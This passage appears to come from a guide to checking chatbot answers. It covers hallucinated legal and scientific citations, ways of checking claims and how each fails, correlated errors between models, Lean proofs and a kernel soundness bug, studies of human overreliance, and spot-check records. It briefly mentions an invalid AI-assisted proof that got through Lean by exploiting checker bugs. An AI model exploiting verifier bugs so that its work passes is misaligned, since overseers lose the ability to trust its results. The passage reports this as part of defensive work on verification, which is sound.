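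The firm's lawyers told the court that the citations were typing errors, and one of them denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that someone might have. Toohey reports in *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* that the court suspended both lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The judges wrote that an honest correction and an apology might have led to a lighter penalty. Much of the loss therefore came from what the lawyers did after finding the error. Their clients, a family seeking asylum, won their appeal anyway.

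The ruling requires lawyers to read every authority they cite, no matter who or what found it, but does not forbid them to use AI. A lawyer who considered only the likely fine might decide that reading a minor case wasn't worth $150, but the duty exists partly to protect clients and courts, who bear losses that such a lawyer ignores.

Scientists risk less from a false reference, and they also skip the check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI invented 146,932 of those from 2025. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Researchers are rarely fined for citing a nonexistent paper, and much of the burden falls on readers who go looking for it.

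Looking up a citation catches only invented cases. The Ninth Circuit warns that inaccurate descriptions of real cases may be the greater danger in the long run, because they are harder to notice. For example, the immigration firm asked to replace its two invented cases with real ones, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but when the judges read them, neither supported the point the firm had cited it for.

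## Checking a claim, and how each method fails

Suppose you want a 20 mph speed limit on your road, and you ask a chatbot whether such limits work. It tells you about a British town (the town and the answer are invented):

"Eastmere introduced a 20 mph limit on 4 March 2019. Road injuries fell by 40% over the following year. The council's *Road Safety Review* (2021) called the scheme 'a clear success'. A 20 mph limit would therefore prevent 40% of the injuries on your road."

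The first step, before copying this into a petition, is to split it into claims that could be right or wrong separately. The sentence about the review contains two, because the review could exist without including those words. The next steps are to mark the claims the petition depends on, choose a check for each, and write down the results.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The limit began on 4 March 2019 | Read the council's legal notice | Wrong: it began on 4 September 2019 |
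| Injuries fell by 40% in a year | Recalculate from the review's figures (20 before, 12 after) | Confirmed |
| The review exists | Find it on the council's website | Confirmed |
| It called the scheme "a clear success" | Read the whole sentence | Misleading: "It is too early to call the scheme a clear success" |
| Your road would have 40% fewer injuries | Ask a road safety engineer | Not confirmed |

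The date matters because the year after September 2019 includes the first Covid lockdown, when there was much less traffic, so the limit may not be what reduced the injuries. Many people would skip the date because it looks like the least important claim. It helps to mark a claim as important whenever the conclusion depends on it, even if the dependence isn't obvious.

The 40% is calculated correctly, but from small numbers. Even if the limit had no effect and traffic stayed the same, two years with 32 injuries in total would differ by eight or more about one time in five. The petition could still give the figures 20 and 12, with a note about the lockdown, but it shouldn't promise a 40% reduction.

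If you skip a claim because checking it isn't worth the effort, it helps to write "not checked" next to it, because a month later a blank is easy to mistake for a confirmation. It also helps to copy the passage that settled each claim, since web pages change.

### Opening the cited source

If you open the source, you will quickly spot an invented reference or a wrong number. Catching a distorted quotation takes more care. If you searched the Eastmere review for "a clear success", you would find the phrase, but in a sentence that means the opposite. To check a statistic, you need to see what it counts, where, and over what period.

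This check doesn't catch errors in the source itself. A careful reader who relied on the trivia answer key that credited Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles would have rejected a true answer.

You can ask another model to compare a claim with its source, but its objections need checking too. In the biography test described earlier, Meyer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the Wikipedia article on each person and had it judge DeepSeek's 100 claims. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers read those 20 themselves and overturned 15 of the verdicts. They didn't recheck the claims Sonnet accepted, so nobody knows how many errors it missed. The articles also left 12 of the 100 claims unsettled, even though Wikipedia is an obvious place to look up a biography.

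### Finding another source

A second source adds little if it copied the first. Ten news sites may all repeat one press release, so it helps to trace a claim back to its original source, such as the person who counted the injuries in an accident or signed an official notice. This is especially important for rumors.

Searching is a poor way to check claims that something has never happened or been done before. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). If you search for earlier work and find none, recording where you looked is more accurate than writing "confirmed".

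### Recomputing or running a test

Redoing a calculation catches slips in arithmetic but not a wrong input or a badly chosen formula, which is how the 40% passed. Starting again from the original figures is better than reading through the model's working, because a plausible step is easy to accept once it is written down.

If the answer is a program, you can run it, but a test shows only that the program works in the cases you tried. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, ten randomly chosen tests will all pass about 90% of the time. By the rule of three from the section on error rates, about 300 randomly chosen tests must all pass to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing an unusual input, such as an empty file or a date in a leap year, often reveals more than testing another ordinary one.

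### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question in a new conversation works well for catching pure guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so asking twice would have given a warning. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as DeepSeek Flash did with four of its nine trivia errors.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often unanimous answers to medical questions are wrong. On three benchmarks, all eight answers collected for a question agreed 55% to 59% of the time, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a test for specialists, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

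Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in the experiment. Giving it documents with evidence against the answer changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. For example, if 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, and the documents changed 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, the model would change 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to look further, since the original would be wrong nearly half the time. But 120 of the 936 unchanged answers would also be wrong, an error rate of about 13%, compared with 15% before the check.

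A model may spot an error and still not act on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, had twelve openly available models judge a suggested answer to a problem and, in a separate trial, solve the same problem with that suggestion in view. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a wrong suggestion still used it 93% to 100% of the time. If you ask a model to check a report and then revise it, comparing the revision with its list of errors can show whether it fixed them.

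### Asking a different model

Tanise Pagnan Ceron, a researcher at Bocconi University, describes a friend who planned to ask ChatGPT for a diet for his aging dog, then estimate the answer's accuracy by comparing it with answers from Claude or DeepSeek. She was appalled, because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share mistakes.

The value of checking one model's answers against another's depends on how often both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the second model will be wrong on about ten of the questions the first got wrong, and at worst will give the same wrong answer to all of them. But if their errors are correlated, the second model might repeat 60 of the first model's errors and get the other 40 questions right.

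| | Independent errors | 60% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Same wrong answer | at most 10 | 60 |
| Different answers | at least 180 | 80 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | at most 1.2% | 6.5% |

If two models' errors are independent, agreement between them cuts the chance of an error from 10% to about 1%. If the models share errors, agreement cuts the chance only to 6.5%, and the second model exposes just 40 of the first model's 100 mistakes. In either case, the first model is wrong about half the time when the two disagree, so a disagreement is always worth following up.

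The 60% combines how often the second model is also wrong with how often it then picks the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the second rate on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the second model would repeat 60% of the first one's errors if it was wrong on about 69% of the questions the first one missed.

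A majority vote among the 15 models in that test was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weaker models can't alone explain this, because if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

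An earlier study of many more models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors coincided more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. On one set of tests with three wrong options per question, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The link with accuracy means that two excellent models may catch fewer of each other's mistakes than one would hope, although they also make fewer mistakes.

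Some of the evidence is encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues for consensus between models, found that its whole panel agreed on a wrong answer to only six of 198 science problems. The researchers inspected those six and judged four, or 2% of all the problems, to be genuine shared errors. Each of the four came from a habit the models shared. In a chemistry problem, for example, every model gave an enthalpy per mole, which is the usual convention but was wrong there.

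Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the problem for open questions, because they offer only a few wrong answers. When the three chatbots in the first section made up expansions of PGGB, each gave a different one, so anyone who compared them would have become suspicious. Models tend to invent different details but repeat the same popular misconceptions and conventions, so a second model is more useful for checking an obscure name than for checking something that many people get wrong.

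Asking the same model again may also miss errors that different models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually kept giving that answer when asked repeatedly. The sample is small, and the result of at least one comparison could be due to chance.

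A model from another developer is a sensible choice for a second check, whether it is recalling facts or judging another model's response. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges, which is a different task from recalling facts. Of the combinations it tried, mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

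Giving the second model your original question also works better than pasting in the first model's answer. Kawada and Kellis found that models are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if they already assigned it a high probability. The second model is therefore least likely to reject an error that both models tend to make.

### Asking a specialist

Of these checks, only asking a road safety engineer can reveal that you asked the wrong question. If drivers on your road already average 21 mph, a new limit will change little, whatever happened in Eastmere. Specialists are most useful for inferences like this, where there is no document to look up.

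Experts also make mistakes, and you may not be able to tell from their confidence when they are wrong, as the experiment with 118 doctors showed. It helps to ask a narrow question within the expert's own field, and to ask what evidence would change their mind. Asking before you show them the model's answer keeps their opinion as independent as possible.

A specialist's time is expensive, so do the cheap checks first. The engineer shouldn't have to discover that the starting date was wrong.

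### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest check, a formal proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step against the basic rules of logic. If the kernel works properly, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof.

People rarely used such checks because formal proofs took so long to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, a famous result about stacking spheres, took about 20 person-years. This year Anthropic used AI to produce a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

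The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily the meaning can differ. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

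People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. Xena found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it.

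The same problem arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations physicists use for the strong nuclear force have a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

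OpenAI's formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Lean can't detect that, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem, published on 2 December, shows what a careful check of the statement involves. The problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for moving the points of a space, in this case a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the origin alone, into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't, so the answer is no.

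*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the small independent site Go Check Yourself, traced the formal statement back to its definitions and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had found counterexamples on the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. The site then ran the proof through three separate checkers, and all three accepted it.

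The auditors also tested whether the checks could fail. They removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the altered version. You can test any method of checking the same way, by mixing claims you know are false into the list. If you add three and the method passes two, its detection rate on those claims is only one in three.

The result contradicts two preprints from 2023 that each claimed to prove that every such operator has an invariant subspace. One was by Per Enflo, who had constructed one of the Banach space examples. A formal proof can settle such a disagreement without anyone weighing the experts' reputations.

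The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the file exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Two programs, like two models, check each other much better when neither has copied from the other.

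Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving the report. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs the checker works correctly. Breitner, who created con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to.

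A Lean check also doesn't cover an explanation published alongside the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the two don't correspond. The theorem can still be right, but someone who borrows a step from the written version can't assume Lean checked it.

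### Where no cheap and complete check exists

Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked with anything like Lean. A useful concept for the remaining checks is Kawada and Kellis's "certificate", a test that every right answer passes and that takes less work than finding the answer. An answer that fails must be wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

You can check the last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 without doing the whole sum. Because 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. A second quick test is to replace each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit is left. The calculation becomes 4 × 1 + 6 = 10, which reduces to 1. The correct answer, 127, also reduces to 1, but 137 reduces to 2, so 137 must be wrong. A wrong answer passes both tests only if it is off by a multiple of 90.

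Kawada and Kellis list the cheap tests available in different fields. Some of them catch every error, and others catch very few:

| Problem | Cheap test | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Last digit | Any that are off by a multiple of 10 |
| Equations with one solution | Put the values back into the equations | None |
| Genes in a family tree | Check that every child could have inherited them | None, if the check covers the whole tree |
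| Word problems | Is the size reasonable? | Every wrong value of a reasonable size |
| Physics problems | Does the sign fit the laws of physics? | Every wrong value with the right sign |

The last two are plausibility checks. They are worth a few seconds and will catch a dose a thousand times too large, but they are weak against the errors that models tend to make. A test's detection rate depends on the kind of error. Checking the last digit of a sum catches about 90% of random wrong answers but none that are off by exactly ten. A plausibility check would catch most random dates for the Eastmere limit, but a model trained on thousands of council notices will make up a date in a sensible year. Most hallucinations will pass this kind of check because they are plausible by definition.

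When the quick tests are too weak, you can recompute the answer from scratch. This catches far more errors, but it may take as long as doing the job without a model. In history, law and medicine there is often nothing to recompute, so the best available check is a document or a person, and either may be wrong.

The closest you could come to fully checking the claim about your road would be to introduce the limit and count injuries for several years, but you have to decide about the petition long before then. The engineer's opinion is the best evidence you can get in time, and you should record it as an opinion, not a confirmation.

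## Keeping trust in line with the model's record

People often accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. In three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave secretly set an AI assistant to be wrong about half the time. When participants consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice 73% of the time.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

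Each participant attempted seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. An assistant built on GPT-4o appeared next to each puzzle, and participants could use it or ignore it. A hidden instruction made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

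The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no assistant.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access also raised their average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident.

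The 79.8% overstates the damage, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them would have given the assistant's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the assistant on only about half of the puzzles, so their accuracy fell by roughly 27 percentage points when they consulted it and it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about 46 points when they consulted it and it was right.

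Even this assistant helped overall. Participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. An assistant that people treated the same way would lower their accuracy only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when they use a calculator. They counted everyone who followed wrong advice as having surrendered. But some of those people may have worked through the puzzle, reached the same wrong answer and taken the assistant's agreement as confirmation.

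They also concede that surrender isn't inherently irrational, because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Someone who solves 46% of such puzzles alone should follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, unless they have a good way of spotting its errors. Shaw and Nave worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the assistant was wrong. People with the time limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without it (72.3% and 74.6%). But in the data from all three experiments, people with the time limit were much less likely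 to reject wrong advice and then find the right answer.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
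| Solved when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback made people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Much of the improvement probably came from people trying harder, since accuracy also rose by 22 points on the puzzle without the assistant. Wrong advice still left the rewarded group 19 points below its accuracy without the assistant, compared with 12 points for the other group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Chatbot users also rarely find out immediately whether an answer was right.

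### Explanations and evidence

Many chatbots show a summary of their reasoning, which might help people spot a wrong answer or might just persuade them that it's right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this by asking high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

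| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, and the full reasoning didn't raise it at all. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest in the group that saw arguments on both sides, at 40.9%. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so even the seven-point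 fall in acceptance of wrong answers could be due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

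Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks best when half of the answers are wrong, but it may not be best for a more accurate model. Suppose a model was wrong 10% of the time and people still responded in the same way. Out of 100 answers, people who saw the full reasoning would accept about 67 right ones and 5.4 wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against would accept about 61 right ones and 4.7 wrong ones. Showing both arguments would then be better only if the harm of accepting a wrong answer was more than about nine times the benefit of accepting a right one.

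Palod and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the answers against. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and two documents of evidence that people could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

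Adding an explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict. This conflicts with earlier work, including a large experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the documents made up for differences between the explanations. That may be right, but everyone in their experiment had the documents, so it couldn't measure their effect.

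The study does show that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

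The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. Statistics can still be wrong, so it is worth finding out who published them.

### How much people check in practice

Participants in these experiments knew that their job was to judge answers, whereas people using a chatbot are usually trying to get something else done. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these exchanges, and carried on without doing so in the rest.

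This doesn't mean that people checked 28.7% of the answers. The records can't show whether someone looked up an answer in another window, and the study left out answers that got no reply. It also counted questions such as "Are you sure?", which only ask the same model again. Another AI model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it marked as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many it missed.

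Users also had few sources they could check. About 32% of the answers mentioned an authority such as research, a report or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address in the saved records. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five of these exchanges, people questioned over 70% of the answers in the tenth with the most questioning. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). Part of the reason may be that people can tell something is wrong when a program won't run.

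People describe themselves as more careful than the chat records suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* includes a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, in which about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Respondents most often checked by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources. The survey and the chat records are compatible, because the records mostly miss these checks and someone who looks up one answer in ten can truthfully say they check sometimes.

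About 45% of the respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. In the same paper's experiment, similar participants rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones.

Asking a follow-up question doesn't guarantee that someone will reject an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies and recorded what 77 people did on screen. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. The people most affected by the falsehoods tended to skip the instructions, paste in whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot about a claim but accepted it anyway. The people least affected read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

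These are correlations, so making someone read the instructions might not make them more careful. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot, which probably encouraged reliance. Still, anyone can notice when they are pasting a paragraph they haven't read.

### Why checking can decay as models improve

It makes sense to check less as models improve, because each check is less likely to find an error. But people can stop too soon. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and your checks catch 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 errors get through. If a better model is wrong only 3% of the time but you stop checking, 30 get through. The error rate would have to fall to a fifth of its old level, or 2%, before you could stop checking without letting more errors through.

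When a system has worked well for a long time, the people supervising it monitor it less closely and can miss a failure. Psychologists who study pilots and others who supervise machines call this automation complacency. With a chatbot, each check that finds no error can feel like wasted effort, and after fifty of them a user may be tempted to skip the next one.

People who keep checking may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, which resemble baggage screening, people look through images for a target such as a knife, and they miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. One explanation is that they get used to finding nothing and stop looking sooner. If the same is true of reading, someone who has approved 200 accurate summaries may be less likely to notice an error in the next one.

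The evidence for language models is much thinner. Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, and roughly half of the advice was wrong in Shaw and Nave's. These experiments show that people accept wrong answers even when errors are common, which makes complacency plausible. But they didn't compare common errors with rare ones or follow people for months as a model improved. The visual search finding is even less direct evidence, because reading a summary is different from looking for a knife in a picture.

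People could also lose the skills that checking requires. Shaw and Nave cite research reporting that doctors who repeatedly rely on AI during endoscopy, an examination with a camera inside the body, can get worse at performing it without AI. Those systems weren't chatbots, but a lawyer who stops reading cases could plausibly lose some of the ability to notice a bad summary.

### Losing trust after one mistake

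People can also give up on a useful system after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the experiment from *When Should I Trust This?*, trust in the chatbot fell about three times as much when people learned an answer was wrong as it rose when they learned one was right. One person interviewed for the same paper said that after an error marked as high-confidence, "I would probably not use AI again."

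A large drop was reasonable in that experiment because each participant had seen only one answer. Early errors are evidence of a high error rate. A model that is wrong 20% of the time has a 67% chance of making at least one error in its first five answers, compared with 5% for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

An error means much less after a long record than after a short one. If a model has made one error in 60 answers and then makes another, its observed error rate rises from 1.7% to 3.3%. By the method in the section on error rates, the upper limit rises from about 8% to 10%. That is a reason to check somewhat more on similar questions, but not to abandon the model. The seriousness of a mistake is mainly evidence of how much harm an error can do, not of how often errors happen, even though a serious mistake feels like stronger evidence against the model.

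Seeing errors doesn't always put people off good advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who got immediate feedback followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. This result covers only the puzzles where they chose to consult the assistant, so it wouldn't show whether some of them had stopped using it.

People can also get little from an accurate model for reasons other than distrust. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap arose because people rejected good advice. Some of it could have arisen because they left out symptoms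 or misunderstood the replies.

### Remedies that don't discourage good use

A good remedy makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. Standing disclaimers do poorly by this standard. Earlier evidence on general warnings was weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which an advance warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. People who respond this way lose some of the benefit of right answers without being protected from wrong ones.

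Highlighting doubtful words at least shows people where to look. But *When Should I Trust This?* cites an experiment in which highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment, with 400 people, that tested highlighting and a standing disclaimer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but neither generally made people better at knowing when to follow the model. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have. Highlighting should work better if the marked words are more likely to be wrong than the unmarked ones, so it is worth checking a few of each.

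Factuality indicators are labels that show a chatbot's confidence or its sources. *When Should I Trust This?* compared several in an experiment with 5,151 people and found only small differences in first impressions, and these differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Source icons earned slightly more trust than confidence percentages, even though participants saw a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the indicators would reduce overreliance.

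Giving people easy access to evidence is more promising. It clearly gets them to look at the evidence, and in the large experiment on explanations that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers. A team can ask the model to put the relevant passage and a link next to each important claim. Someone still has to open the link, because the model may have invented or distorted the passage.

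Another remedy is to answer the question yourself before you see the model's answer. This makes it harder to accept the model's answer without thinking, but Liu and colleagues warn that such methods take effort and can lead people to rely on the model too little. To see how that can happen, suppose you are right 70% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and your errors are independent of the model's.

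| Out of 100 questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both right | 63 |
| Only the model right | 27 |
| Only you right | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 |

If you always preferred your own answer, your accuracy would be 70%, and you would have been better off accepting everything the model told you. If you instead looked up every question on which you and the model disagreed, you would catch at least seven of its ten errors with 34 to 37 checks. It is therefore better to check a disagreement than to assume that the model is wrong. Answering first makes most sense when you can produce a rough answer in a few seconds, such as by estimating a total before you ask for the exact figure.

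In routine spot checks, a supervisor picks a few answers at random and has someone check them fully, even if they look fine. This won't stop most individual errors, but it measures how often the model is wrong and keeps people in practice. If checkers rarely find anything, the supervisor can plant some known errors, as airport security systems do by showing screeners images of fake weapons. Checkers then see errors more often, and the supervisor learns what share they catch, but someone has to remove any planted errors they miss. The experiments in this section didn't test either method, so the case for them rests on statistics and on experience in other kinds of work.

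### Keeping a record

Suppose a small bookkeeping firm uses a chatbot to answer questions about payroll and pensions. The firm could keep the chatbot's record in a shared spreadsheet, with one line for each answer that someone checks.

| Date | Model version | Subject | Why checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A | Payroll | Random | Right |
| 3 March | A | Pensions | Looked odd | Wrong: used last year's limit |
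| 4 March | A | Pensions | Large payment | Right |
| 5 March | A | Payroll | Random | Right |

The reason for each check matters because answers that look odd are probably wrong more often than the rest. An error rate calculated from all the lines together would probably be too high, and the firm might give up on a good model. The rate would be too low if the firm recorded only the errors that caused trouble. The random checks give the fairest estimate, and the other lines help show what kinds of mistakes to look for.

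The firm can start by checking the model's first 60 answers on each subject, with payroll and pensions counted separately. If no more than one is wrong, it can switch to checking one in five of the later answers on that subject, chosen at random. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about an 88% chance of passing this test, compared with just over 1% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

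From then on, the firm looks at the latest 20 random checks on each subject. If two or more are wrong, it goes back to checking everything. The chance of this happening in any one batch of 20 depends on how often the model is really wrong:

| True error rate | Chance of two or more errors in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 93% |

A single mistake doesn't trigger the rule, which protects the firm from overreacting to bad luck but also makes the rule slow to respond to a rise in errors. It takes 100 answers to produce 20 random checks, and if the error rate has risen to 10%, about eight wrong answers will go unchecked in that time. The firm should therefore check every answer that could lead to a large or irreversible loss, however good the record is. The limits of 60, 20 and two errors are a starting point, and a firm with more to lose could choose stricter ones.

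After a model update, the firm should start a new count. The quickest way to begin is to ask the new version a set of settled questions, perhaps the 60 from the earlier test, after confirming that the official answers haven't changed. The set should include questions the old version got right as well as ones it got wrong, or the new version will look better than it is.

Comparing the answers one by one is worthwhile because versions with equal scores can make different mistakes. For example, both versions might get 57 of the 60 questions right, but the new one might correct all three old mistakes and make three new ones about pensions. The firm could then go straight to random checks on payroll but keep checking every pension answer until the new version has a record on pensions.

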